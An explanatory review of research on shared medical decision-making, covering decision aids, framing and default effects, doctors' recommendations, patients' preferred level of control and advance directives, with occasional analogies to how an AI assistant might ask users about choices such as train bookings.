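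*Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* reports on a trial of a programme at six American hospitals that trained clinicians and gave decision aids to people with severe heart failure who were considering a heart pump. Patients knew more and their choices agreed better with their values, but regret, decisional conflict, depression and quality of life were about the same as before the programme. The trial can't show whether the better agreement did patients little good or whether general questionnaires can't detect the good it did in people who were so ill.

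### The time it takes

Decision aids have little effect on the length of consultations, despite clinicians' worries about time. In the 2024 review, using an aid during the visit made it 1.5 minutes longer (0.8 to 2.2 minutes, from eight trials with 2,702 participants). When patients used the aid beforehand, there was no clear difference. Consultations were an estimated 3 minutes shorter, but this estimate came from only 420 people, and the true difference could be anything from 7.8 minutes shorter to 1.9 minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues also found practically no difference in length in four surgical trials.

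These figures include only time in the consultation, not the time a patient spends at home watching a video or filling in a worksheet. For an AI assistant, the user's time matters most, and someone booking a train might need less than a minute and a half to choose one without help.

### When decision aids make no difference

Several recent trials of decision aids have found little or no benefit, often where patients were already well informed. In a trial published in 2026, *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice*, six hospitals introduced an aid for people considering a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Median scores for decisional conflict were 12.5 out of 100 with the aid and 16.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups reported that their clinicians involved them a great deal, which left little to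 improve.

*Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (2025) reported a similar result. On the scale for feeling uninformed, women averaged 18 with the aid and 19 without it. Two earlier trials compared online aids with improved standard care, such as a good leaflet, and also found no significant difference in decisional conflict. An aid probably helps most when the alternative is poor. The Cochrane averages may therefore not apply to every clinic, because "usual care" in those 209 trials included giving people nothing.

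Hospitals can also try to change usual care. Scheibler, Geiger and Wehkamp (2024) evaluated SHARE TO CARE, a programme for introducing shared decision-making throughout a university hospital in Kiel, Germany. It trained doctors, taught nurses to coach patients through decisions, encouraged patients to take part and built decision aids into their treatment. A programme on this scale is closer to everyday practice than a trial of one leaflet, but the researchers compared the hospital before and after the programme, so other changes over the same period could explain part of any difference.

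Timing may explain why another decision aid failed. *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision‐Making* describes an online trial by Zadro and others, who gave the aid to people already on a waiting list and considering shoulder surgery. It had no effect on whether they intended to have the operation, how conflicted they felt or how many made an informed choice. The researchers mainly blamed when and how people received it. A later team adapted the aid for clinicians to use in primary care, earlier in the decision, and reported more promising results, though from a less rigorous study. If timing was the problem, people who have waited months for an operation may no longer think of it as a choice, and users who have settled on a plan may likewise not reconsider it when an AI assistant asks about their preferences.

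## How does the wording of a question change the answer?

Changing one word in a doctor's question can change the patient's answer. Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but they often mention only one in response to an opening such as "What can I do for you today?" In an experiment that the review describes, patients were more likely to raise their other concerns if the doctor asked "Is there something else you'd like to discuss?" than if the doctor used "anything" instead of "something". Both versions ask for the same information, but "anything" seems to make patients more likely to say no.

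The effect of wording is a bigger problem when the question is about what someone values. A patient's knee is sore whether or not they remember to mention it, but a patient who would choose surgery under one wording and radiation under another may not have a settled preference for the doctor to discover.

### Counting the living or the dead

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) ran the best-known experiment on the effect of wording, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of living and others read the chances of dying. Carleton College's teaching page *Options for treating a cancer* gives figures for a choice of this kind.

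| Out of 100 people | Alive after surgery | Alive after radiation | Dead after surgery | Dead after radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When treatment ends | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

The two columns on the right contain no new information, since anyone can get them by subtracting the others from 100. But in all three of McNeil and colleagues' groups, including the physicians despite their training, surgery was substantially more attractive to people who read the chances of living than to people who read the chances of dying.

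The wording may change the answer because people seem to respond to the ratio between two numbers as well as to the difference, much as they do when they hear that a pill "halves the risk". In the table, surgery is worse at first and better later. When the results are given as the number of people alive, surgery's early disadvantage looks small (90 against 100) and its later advantage looks large (34 against 22, or about 50% more). When they are given as the number dead, the early disadvantage looks large (10 against none) and the later advantage looks modest (66 against 78).

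If that is right, the wording that favours treatment should depend on the numbers, and a Norwegian trial fits this. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, recruited 1,528 people through a television programme and asked them to imagine being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure. Without a drug, 70 in 1,000 men like him would develop heart disease or a stroke within ten years. The researchers assumed that the drug would cut this by a fifth, to 56. Some participants read how many men would become ill, and 66.4% said they would take the drug. Others read how many would stay free of both conditions, which works out at 944 with the drug and 930 without, and 55.9% said they would take it. The positive wording made the drug less attractive, although it had made surgery more attractive in the earlier experiment.

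Participants who received no information were the most likely to accept the drug, at 80.3%. Carling and colleagues then showed everyone all the wordings and more detail about the condition, and asked again. Overall acceptance fell to 46.9%, but still ranged from 39.7% among those who had first read about men who escape illness to 52.6% among those who had first read nothing. Correcting a one-sided question afterwards therefore doesn't completely undo its effect.

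Giving people both wordings from the start seems sensible, but their answers may not fall halfway between those that each wording produces alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, leaned more towards surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar pattern in a study of a more toxic but more effective treatment. People found the treatment less desirable when they read only the negative wording than when they read the positive wording or both.

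Researchers disagree about how much wording matters outside experiments. Peng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, gave each of 500 undergraduates one of five medical problems, worded positively or negatively, and found that the wording had a significant effect for every problem. But in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 students were about equally ready to use a treatment whichever way the researchers worded its results.

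The evidence that casts most doubt on wording effects comes from Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, which combined 35 studies of 16,342 people. In 11 studies that compared wordings such as "two-thirds survive" and "one-third die", the average difference in persuasiveness was 0.07 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.37). In 16 studies that compared describing the benefits of acting with describing the drawbacks of not acting, the effect on behaviour was just as small. The reviewers concluded that wording may have little if any consistent effect on what people do.

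The word "consistent" matters because if positive wording makes people favour surgery and reject a blood pressure drug, an average over both could be close to zero even though wording changed many answers. The reviewers also found differences between studies that they couldn't explain. Only one study in the review measured whether "survive" or "die" changed anyone's behaviour, and the search for studies ended in 2007. Wording does affect imaginary choices, though the effect varies, and there is too little evidence to estimate how much it affects actual choices.

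### An option that is already ticked

A default is the option that takes effect if the person says nothing. Defaults affect answers even when the rest of the question stays the same. Researchers have tested this with people making real decisions about the end of their lives.

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues recruited 132 patients with incurable chest diseases. Each patient filled in an advance directive, a document stating the care a person wants if they become too ill to decide. One version had an X already marked beside care that puts comfort first, another had the X beside care that extends life, and a third had no marks. Patients could choose differently by crossing out the X and initialling another option.

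Among the patients who returned the form, 77% chose comfort when it was already marked, 61% when nothing was, and 43% when life extension was marked. The pattern was similar for particular treatments, such as a feeding tube, which 54% declined on the comfort form and 26% declined on the life-extension form.

A researcher then phoned the patients, explained the trick, read their choices back to them and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 did. One sent in a new form that changed only the person who would decide for him, and the other never returned one. Halpern and colleagues inferred that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preference about such care. That may be true, but a valid form needed two witnesses or a notary, so a patient with mild doubts had a good reason to leave the form as it was.

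Later trials showed an effect in the same direction. In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), 264 patients returned valid forms, and the shares choosing comfort were 63.5%, 49.5% and 37.5%, though clinical outcomes didn't differ. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) surveyed 179 people with advanced cancer in China. Comfort care was chosen by 32.6% when it was preselected and 16.3% when it was only listed first. The default affected the Chinese patients' choices even though they were much less inclined towards comfort care than the Americans.

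Some critics object to defaults because people don't notice them. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that they "typically work best in the dark", which implies that a warning should weaken them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015) by asking university alumni and newspaper readers to fill in an imaginary advance directive. They told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, then had everybody fill in the form again with nothing preselected. The table shows how often people chose comfort over five life-prolonging treatments, such as a ventilator.

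| When people answered | Comfort preselected | Life extension preselected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| On a blank form, after hearing about the default they had been given | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning weakened the default's effect but didn't remove it. The last row is the most striking, because these people knew they had been given their first form at random, and they had to choose again even if they wanted to keep their first answers. Laziness can't easily explain the 11-point difference. Perhaps people had come to regard their first answers as their own.

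In the same experiment, the default had no effect on a broader question, whether doctors should aim for comfort or a longer life. More than three-quarters of people chose comfort on every version of the form. A default has most influence over people who don't already know what they want, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated people had firmer views than Halpern's patients. Education may not be the reason, since patients in Halpern's trial who had been to college departed from the default about as often as those who hadn't, though the researchers knew the education of only 36 patients.

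For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent is a message such as "I'll book the 6:10 unless you tell me otherwise." If the medical results carry over, a user's silence is weak evidence that they prefer the 6:10, even if the assistant has explained that it will treat silence as agreement.

### When the doctor has a favourite

Doctors can also influence an answer by mentioning which option they like. Pieterse and colleagues separated this from the effect of saying that there is a choice. They showed 684 people, about half of them patients, a video of four or five minutes in which an actor playing a doctor described two treatments. Participants imagined being the patient. The four versions of the video varied whether the doctor stressed the choice and whether the doctor revealed a favourite.

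To stress the choice, he said it was important to discuss "what is important to you and what feels best for you". People who heard this expected slightly more room to take part in the decision, rating it 5.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. This wording didn't improve their understanding, satisfaction or trust.

A gain of 0.2 points is tiny, and Pieterse and colleagues doubt that it matters clinically. But a large gain was hard to produce in this experiment, because the doctor in every version said the patient was eligible for two treatments, so even the comparison group knew there was a choice. In the cancer videos, the doctor accidentally left out a line saying the treatments were equally effective, and the gain was larger (5.3 against 4.9). A doctor who normally mentions only one treatment might make more difference by mentioning both, but this experiment can't show how much.

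The doctor revealed his favourite by saying he had "very good experiences" with one treatment and that patients generally did very well on it, though he still called both options good. Participants then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (the doctor's favourite) to 10 (the alternative). The average was 4.7 when he revealed his favourite and 5.3 when he didn't. Participants didn't feel significantly more excluded from the decision when he revealed it, so a doctor who relied on patients to complain about pressure would probably miss it.

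Most participants (88%) said that a doctor's preference would influence them at least somewhat, and 81% said they would appreciate this. Pieterse and colleagues also report that the remarks swayed people regardless of how much influence they expected. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted for people's expectations, which doesn't show whether those who expected to resist were swayed less.

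An outright recommendation also changes minds. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 201 people, nearly all students, imagined tearing a knee ligament. They read about surgery and physiotherapy, which work about equally well for most people with this injury, and stated a preference. They then heard a doctor recommend one of the two, chosen at random, and answered again. On average, their preferences shifted towards the recommended treatment.

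Measuring preferences before and after the doctor's recommendation makes this experiment more convincing than a single comparison, but the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't remember which treatment the doctor had recommended. The result therefore applies to people who were paying attention, and recommendations may have less effect on people who weren't.

Real patients may be more susceptible than students with healthy knees. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a prostate cancer study in which Scherr and others found that the doctor's recommendation influenced the treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendations depended mainly on the patient's age and tissue findings, not on his attitudes. This is partly reasonable, since age and tumour type affect which treatments make sense. But if the choice was preference-sensitive, the men were following advice that took little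 account of what they wanted.

A doctor can steer a patient's choice without openly recommending anything. The review of consultation wording describes neurologists and cancer doctors who list several options but make one sound better or rule the others out. It also reports that parents accept vaccinations more often when a paediatrician says "He needs three shots today" than when the paediatrician asks if they are comfortable with three shots. Doctors may use the gentler wording when they expect resistance, so the wording may not cause the difference. More agreement is a good result for a vaccine with clear benefits, but it doesn't help a doctor find out what someone prefers.

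### Exercises that ask what matters

A doctor can give the patient an exercise for working out what matters to her instead of perfecting a single question. Multicriteria decision analysis, which did best in Witteman and colleagues' review, is simple enough to do by hand. The patient divides 100% among the features of the options according to how much each matters to her. Someone then scores each option on each feature, multiplies each score by that feature's percentage and adds up the results for each option.

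Suppose a traveller gives 30% to price and 70% to leaving later. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| | Weight | The 6:10 | The 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% | 10 | 4 |
| Departure time | 70% | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 |

If the traveller reversed the weights, the 6:10 would score higher, at 7.6 to 5.5. The method probably works better than an ordinary worksheet because it connects people's values to the options, so someone about to book the 6:10 can see that it conflicts with what she just said. The traveller needs to see the prices before choosing the weights, since the tickets might differ by £2 or £200.

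Carling and colleagues' trial shows how a simpler exercise can mislead. Before seeing any figures, participants rated, from 0 to 100, avoiding heart disease and stroke (average 93.5), avoiding side effects (74.4) and avoiding the inconvenience of daily pills (45.2). The researchers subtracted the last two ratings from the first, giving an average score of −26.1. Taken literally, a negative score means the drug's drawbacks outweigh its benefit, yet two-thirds of participants initially said they would take it.

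The scores were still useful for comparing people, since those with higher scores were more likely to choose the drug. But people had rated each item separately, and nobody had asked them how many side effects they would put up with to avoid one stroke. A program that told everyone with a negative score to refuse the drug would be basing its advice on an arbitrary feature of the scale.

Urging people to think harder seems to achieve little. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers asked seriously ill hospital patients which treatments they would want in four situations. They made some patients answer on instinct and encouraged others to deliberate, and the two groups' preferences didn't differ. The patients' instincts may already have been sound, or the patients may have needed better information rather than more thought. The result gives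 an AI assistant little reason to add "Take your time and consider this carefully" to its questions.

### Ask first, recommend afterwards

Patients often ask "What would you do?" because they want help, and four-fifths of Pieterse's participants said they would appreciate a doctor's influence. A doctor who worries about steering patients could refuse to recommend anything, but Meinhardt and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people can feel less certain and less satisfied without a recommendation when the evidence is inconclusive. A doctor who has seen hundreds of torn ligaments also knows things that are hard to put in a leaflet.

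However, a recommendation can override what the patient wanted. In the knee experiment, people's certainty and satisfaction rose more when the doctor recommended the treatment they already favoured. When a doctor recommends the other treatment, the patient has to give up either their preference or the reassurance of agreeing with an expert.

As a compromise, Pieterse and colleagues propose that a recommendation fits shared decision-making if it doesn't come too early and takes account of the patient's considerations. As in the three-talk model, the doctor asks what matters to the patient before recommending anything, then gives the patient's answer as the reason. A surgeon might tell Katherine, "You said you dread the journeys to radiotherapy, so I'd lean towards the mastectomy. Have I understood you correctly?" If the surgeon has misunderstood her, she can correct the reason as well as refuse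 the operation.

The order matters because the patient describes her values before she knows which answer would please the doctor. But the order isn't enough on its own, because Meinhardt's participants also stated their preference first and a random recommendation still swayed them. Asking first helps only if the doctor uses the answer, and the experiments described here didn't test a doctor who did. The compromise is therefore a reasonable inference from what goes wrong with early or random recommendations, but it is unproven.

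It also takes longer. That is worthwhile when someone is choosing a pension or deciding whether to accept a job, but less so when they are buying a train ticket they can exchange.

### An illustration: one question worded two ways

Suppose an assistant has found two trains to Edinburgh and needs to ask which one the user wants. Both versions of its question are invented, and no experiment has compared them.

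**Poor:** "I've picked the 6:10, which is a great choice. I'll book it in ten minutes unless you'd rather lose the £20 saving."

A better wording is "Two trains would suit you on Friday. The 6:10 costs £50 and the 9:00 costs £70, and you can exchange either until Thursday. Which matters more to you on this trip, saving £20 or leaving later? I can suggest one once I know, and I won't book anything until you reply."

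In the poor version, the assistant preselects a train, praises it and describes the alternative as a loss. It also leaves out the other train's departure time, so the user can't tell what the £20 would buy. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant learns almost nothing about what they want.

The better version gives both full prices because asking only about the difference makes one train the baseline. "Would you pay £20 more to leave at 9:00?" treats the early train as normal, while "Would you get up three hours earlier to save £20?" treats the later one as normal. Even the better version isn't fully neutral, since it mentions the 6:10 first and implies that only money and time matter. A user who wants to arrive before a lunch appointment would have to bring that up unprompted, so if the trip seems important, the assistant could add, "Is there anything else I should consider?"

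## How many people would rather leave the decision to the expert?

Some patients would rather the doctor decide, so even a well-worded question is a nuisance to them. Some users presumably feel the same about an assistant that asks whether they want to save £20 or leave later. Researchers use the term "control preference" for how much of a decision a person wants to make, from deciding alone to leaving it to the expert.

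### Five options in three groups

Researchers usually measure how much control people want over a medical decision with the Control Preferences Scale, developed by Degner and others. As *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making* explains, the original version has five cards, each using a sentence and a cartoon to show a different role in the decision, and people rank them by comparing two at a time. Many later researchers have asked people to pick just one.

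Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, presented the five options to 71 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. The software they tested, which warns doctors when a transplant is likely to fail, had no effect on how much control patients wanted. *Involving Patients in Weighting Benefits and Harms of Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports answers from 212 patients on a similar scale.

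| Preferred role | Usual group | Kidney transplant | Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| I decide | Active | 8% | 8% |
| I decide after seriously considering my doctor's opinion | Active | 39% | 37% |
| My doctor and I share responsibility | Shared | 44% | 30% |
| My doctor decides after seriously considering my opinion | Passive | 8% | 24% |
| I leave everything to my doctor | Passive | 0% | 1% |

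Almost nobody in either sample wanted to leave everything to the doctor. Nearly all patients in the "passive" group wanted the doctor to consider their opinion before deciding, which a doctor can hardly do without asking for it.

Most researchers use the three groups in the table, but some count sharing the decision as a form of control. *Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia in Malaysia* labels the first three options "autonomous". By that definition, 92% of the kidney patients would be autonomous, although only 48% wanted to make the final decision themselves.

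### How much the answers vary

The share of people in the passive group varies greatly between studies. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* (Brom, Hopmans and colleagues, 2014) includes figures from Degner's 1997 study of women with breast cancer. *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan* (Shamieh, Alarjeh and colleagues, 2023) covers much sicker people. The table also includes Danish men from *Representativeness of personality and involvement preferences in a web-based survey* and Spanish psychiatric outpatients from *Exploring patterns in psychiatric outpatients' preferences for involvement in decision-making* (Mundal, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2021).

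| People asked | Active | Shared | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 kidney transplant patients, Germany | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 6,756 men aged 45 to 70, Denmark | 34.9% | 41.6% | 23.5% |
| 1,012 women with breast cancer, Canada | 22% | 44% | 34% |
| 200 patients with advanced cancer, Jordan | 24.5% | 35% | 40.5% |
| Psychiatric outpatients, Spain | 9.1% | 48.9% | 42% |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between the patients. People with a transplant have already been through kidney failure once, so they may know a good deal about the available treatments. The typical patient in the Jordanian study needed help with daily activities.

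The questionnaires differed too. Shamieh and colleagues used a version with 15 options, which let patients leave the decision to their family as well as their doctor. Eight of these options counted as passive, four as active and three as shared. The Spanish patients each chose two cards, and the order of the two determined their group. The gap between 8% in Berlin and 40.5% in Jordan therefore shows that delegation varies a lot, but it is a poor measure of how much Germans and Jordanians differ.

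People with cancer seem to want more say in decisions than they used to. *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023) combined 33 studies of 17,197 patients and found that preferences had shifted towards active roles over the previous decade, with no difference between people above and below 65. It concludes that a large majority now want an active role. But *Patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement in decision making* (2021), a review of 31 cancer studies, found that a median of 25% of patients preferred an active role, 46% a shared role and 27% a passive role. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the meta-analysis counts shared roles as active.

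*Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making*, an older study by Arora and McHorney, found that 69% of 2,197 Americans with chronic illnesses preferred to leave medical decisions to their physicians. Those patients had conditions such as diabetes, heart failure and depression, so we can learn little about the trend by comparing them with cancer patients in later studies.

### Do patients get the role they want?

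On average, 60% of patients in Brom and colleagues' review had the role they wanted. Those who didn't more often wanted a larger role in 36 groups of patients and a smaller one in nine. The 2021 cancer review found a median match of 70%, which may reflect some improvement.

Even when patients want the doctor to decide, doctors sometimes don't ask for their opinion. In *Are elderly people with co-morbidities involved adequately in medical decision making*, a survey of 153 people who had been in hospital, the largest group (32.7%) wanted the doctor to decide after considering their opinion, but the most common experience was not being asked for it (27.5%).

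Other patients have to decide more than they would like. In *The Patient's Perspective on Shared Decision-Making in Advanced Parkinson's Disease*, 28% of patients reported a more active role than they wanted, and 19% reported a less active one. *Patient-physician concordance* (2004) followed 101 women choosing between a lumpectomy and a mastectomy. Before seeing the surgeon, 47% wanted to share the decision, but afterwards 61% felt they had had the main responsibility. Only 38% of the women agreed with their doctor about how the decision was made, so figures for a patient's "actual" role depend a lot on whom researchers ask.

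Doctors are also bad at guessing which role a patient wants. *Patient preferences versus physician perceptions of treatment decisions in cancer care* (2001) compared the answers of 78 palliative care patients with their doctors' predictions. Doctors chose the right option out of five for 38% of patients, and the right group out of three for 45%. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.14. Guessing that every patient wanted to share the decision would have been right for 63%. The doctors overestimated how many patients wanted a role at either extreme, and predicted a passive role for 32% when only 17% wanted one.

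Talking to patients first doesn't seem to be enough for doctors to learn what role they want. *Treatment decisions for breast carcinoma* (Bruera, Willey and colleagues, 2002) surveyed doctors and patients at the end of a first consultation and found that they agreed about the patient's preferred role in 24 of 57 cases (42%). *Desire for information and involvement in treatment decisions* (Elkin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) studied patients aged 70 and over with advanced bowel cancer and found agreement in 41% of cases. Since 52% of those patients wanted a passive role, some of their doctors must have overestimated how much they wanted to take part.

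### What goes with the wrong role

People who don't get the role they want tend to be more distressed. Fang, Du and colleagues surveyed 223 people in China who were making decisions for a relative in intensive care (*Role Mismatch in Medical Decision-Making Participation Is Associated with Anxiety and Depression*, 2022). Among those whose role didn't match the one they wanted, 90.6% had symptoms of anxiety and 86.5% had symptoms of depression, compared with 57.5% and 63% of the others. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for education, income and other characteristics.

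This is weak evidence that the mismatch caused the distress. The relatives answered all the questions at about the same time, and an anxious person may feel more excluded by the same conversation. Also, 83 of the 96 relatives with a mismatch in Fang and colleagues' study wanted more say than they had, so the study provides very little evidence about what happens to people who have to decide more than they want to.

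Patients whose physician controlled the decision also tend to rate the quality of their care lower. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making*, a news report, describes research by Kenneth Kehl and others that found this link among 5,315 Americans with lung or bowel cancer. Here too the cause could run in either direction, since patients who are unhappy with their treatment may remember having had less say in it.

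### Handing over the work without handing over the values

"You decide" can refer to two jobs. The Canadian researcher Raisa Deber and her colleagues distinguish problem-solving, or finding the one right answer, from decision-making, or choosing the outcomes one most wants. Working out how far Katherine's cancer has spread is problem-solving, which she should leave to her doctors. Judging whether keeping her breast is worth the journeys to radiotherapy is decision-making, because it depends on her values.

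Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber (1996), in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, tested whether patients make the same distinction. They asked 300 people having an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels) at a Toronto hospital to rate who should do each kind of task on a scale from 1 (the doctor only) to 5 (the patient only). For problem-solving, 98.4% of the scores were between 1 and 3. For choosing among outcomes, 78% were between 3 and 5.

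Most patients were content to let the doctor solve the problem or help solve it, but few wanted to hand over the choice of outcomes as well. The contrast is a little weaker than the percentages make it look, because a score of 3, which means sharing, falls in both ranges, so someone who wanted to share everything would fit both results. Also, 22% of the scores for choosing outcomes leaned towards the doctor, so some people delegate that choice too, at least for some decisions.

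Patients were more willing to hand over control in an imaginary case of chest pain, which might kill them, than in cases about urinary problems or fertility. The distinction doesn't easily explain this, since a risk of death doesn't make a doctor a better judge of what the patient values. Perhaps people assume that survival is the only sensible aim when their life is in danger, so only problem-solving remains. They may also hand over control because they are frightened.

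The Control Preferences Scale records who a patient wants to make the final decision, but it doesn't separate knowing which treatment works from knowing what should matter to the patient. A patient who picks "My doctor decides" might mean only that the doctor knows which drug works, or might mean that the doctor also knows what the patient should care about. A doctor who assumes the second when the patient meant the first will stop asking about the patient's priorities too soon.

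The same ambiguity probably affects AI assistants, though Kraetschmer and colleagues studied only patients. A user who says "Just book me something sensible" has clearly delegated the timetable search, but perhaps not the decision about whether saving £20 is worth getting up three hours earlier. Programmers who let a coding agent run without approving each step may likewise be trusting only its technical skill.

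### A settled preference or a habit of deference?

Some patients do want to leave the whole decision to the doctor. The doctor could accept this, as the law allows when a patient clearly waives the discussion, or could suspect that these patients are deferring because they know too little or because nobody has ever asked what they think.

If people delegate mainly because they know too little, those who delegate should know less than those who don't. Becker, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Patients’ Preference for Participation in Medical Decision-Making*, tested this with data from a trial at three Swiss hospitals. Before a ward round, 761 patients stated their preferred role in decisions. Afterwards, they rated their own knowledge and tried to recall their diagnoses, treatments and plans. A researcher checked what they recalled against their records.

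| Average result | Passive (22.4% of patients) | Shared (62.2%) | Active (15.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge, out of 100 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Knowledge checked against records, out of 100 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Trust in physicians, out of 100 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 88.2 |
| Satisfaction with the hospital stay, out of 100 | 91.2 | 88.2 | 83.9 |
| Length of ward round, minutes | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

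The small differences in knowledge could easily be due to chance. Patients who wanted a passive role trusted their physicians more than those who wanted an active one. This suggests that people delegate more out of trust than confusion, and trust is a reasonable basis for letting someone else decide.

But the test covered patients' knowledge of their current care, but not of any alternatives. A woman can recall her diagnosis and tomorrow's scan without realising that she could refuse the scan. Staff also raised sensitive topics, such as treatment failure or social problems, with 66.7% of the passive group and 79.3% of the active group. Patients who delegate may therefore hear less about the issues that would make them want a say in the decision.

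The difference in satisfaction doesn't show that delegating makes people happier. All three groups rated their participation in the ward round between 61 and 63 out of 100, so the patients who wanted more control don't seem to have got it, and some were probably disappointed.

The findings on education partly support the suspicious doctor. In both Jordan and Spain, patients with less schooling were more likely to want a passive role, although in Jordan education no longer predicted who wanted an active role once the researchers accounted for sex and religion. But in Spain, 60% of private patients wanted a passive role, compared with 34% of patients in public clinics, even though the private patients were better educated. The private patients were about ten years older on average, which may explain part of the difference, and they believed more strongly that their mental health depended on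 their psychiatrist. Some had presumably chosen that psychiatrist and were paying for the advice.

The clearest sign of deference comes from Ethiopia. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, 87.2% of 406 patients with chronic diseases agreed that they would go along with their care provider's advice even if they disagreed with it. The figure may be somewhat too high, because agreeing with any of the statements about decisions counted towards deference, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

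People may also adjust their wishes to what doctors offer them. In Brom and colleagues' review, 53% of patients had the role they wanted when asked about their preference before the decision, and 63% did when asked afterwards. These figures come from different studies of different patients, but the gap is what one would expect if some people decided afterwards that they had wanted the role they got.

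Fewer people leave the decision to the clinician after using a decision aid. Van Weert and colleagues found a 39% drop across four trials with older people. But even with better information, most of those who would have delegated still do, which is hard to explain if delegation is nearly always a mistake.

Each explanation seems right for some patients, and a doctor can't tell which applies from the words "You decide". The doctor can explain the options, ask the patient which outcome she would mind most, and then make the decision if she still wants the doctor to. This respects her wish to delegate, and she only has to answer a question or two. Refusing to decide until she has formed her own view would be paternalistic in a different way.

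### Is it enough to ask once?

Asking people how involved they want to be doesn't remove all the guesswork, because their answers can vary with the circumstances. In *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, an interview study of people with advanced cancer, almost all the patients found it hard to choose a card. They could imagine wanting different roles depending on the situation and the type of decision, and one never made a final choice. The Toronto patients' answers also changed with the seriousness of the illness they were imagining.

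Preferences were more consistent in a larger survey. *Patient participation in decisions about disease modifying anti-rheumatic drugs* asked nearly 500 people about four decisions, including whether to start a drug, inject one, or reduce or stop one. For each decision, between 25% and 32% wanted the doctor to decide. In the Berlin kidney trial, 8% of patients preferred a passive role at the start and 7% did at their latest follow-up.

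These steady percentages don't show that each person's preference stayed the same, because people switching in opposite directions could cancel each other out. The rheumatology patients also answered about all four decisions in a single questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to repeat their answers, and the decisions were fairly similar.

How involved someone wants to be in one decision is probably a reasonable guide to the next decision of the same kind, but a poor guide to a more serious one. Brom and colleagues recommend that clinicians raise the subject regularly during an illness. An AI assistant has the same reason to be careful, since someone who says "Don't bother me with details" while booking a train hasn't said how involved they want to be in choosing a pension.

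## Can preferences be collected once, in advance?

People who want a say in decisions without being asked constantly could give standing instructions, which are preferences stated once and applied to later decisions. A traveller gives one by telling an assistant "Always book me an aisle seat", and a patient gives one by signing a form that refuses a ventilator. Patients and doctors have used such forms for decades, so medicine offers the largest test of how well standing instructions work.

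### What advance directives are meant to do

An advance directive takes effect only when the patient can no longer make decisions. It may list treatments the patient would accept or refuse, name a surrogate, or both. McMahan, Hickman and Sudore (2024) write in *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* that the early American forms used difficult legal language and focused narrowly on life-prolonging treatment, and that few people filled them in.

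Advance care planning is the wider process of working out one's values, discussing them with family and clinicians, and recording them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) also includes regularly reviewing what one has recorded in its definition. *Underlying goals of advance care planning (ACP)* identifies five aims in the literature: respecting patients' autonomy, improving care, strengthening relationships, preparing for the end of life and reducing overtreatment. A good family conversation can achieve some of these aims even if no doctor reads the record.

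### Two trials with opposite results

In the American SUPPORT trial, trained nurses asked seriously ill hospital patients what they wanted, told the doctors and encouraged advance care planning. The doctors also received estimates of each patient's chances of survival. Connors and colleagues (1995) reported the results for 4,804 patients in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. Of the patients in the programme, 40% discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% of the others. The programme didn't improve care or outcomes, or reduce the use of hospital resources.

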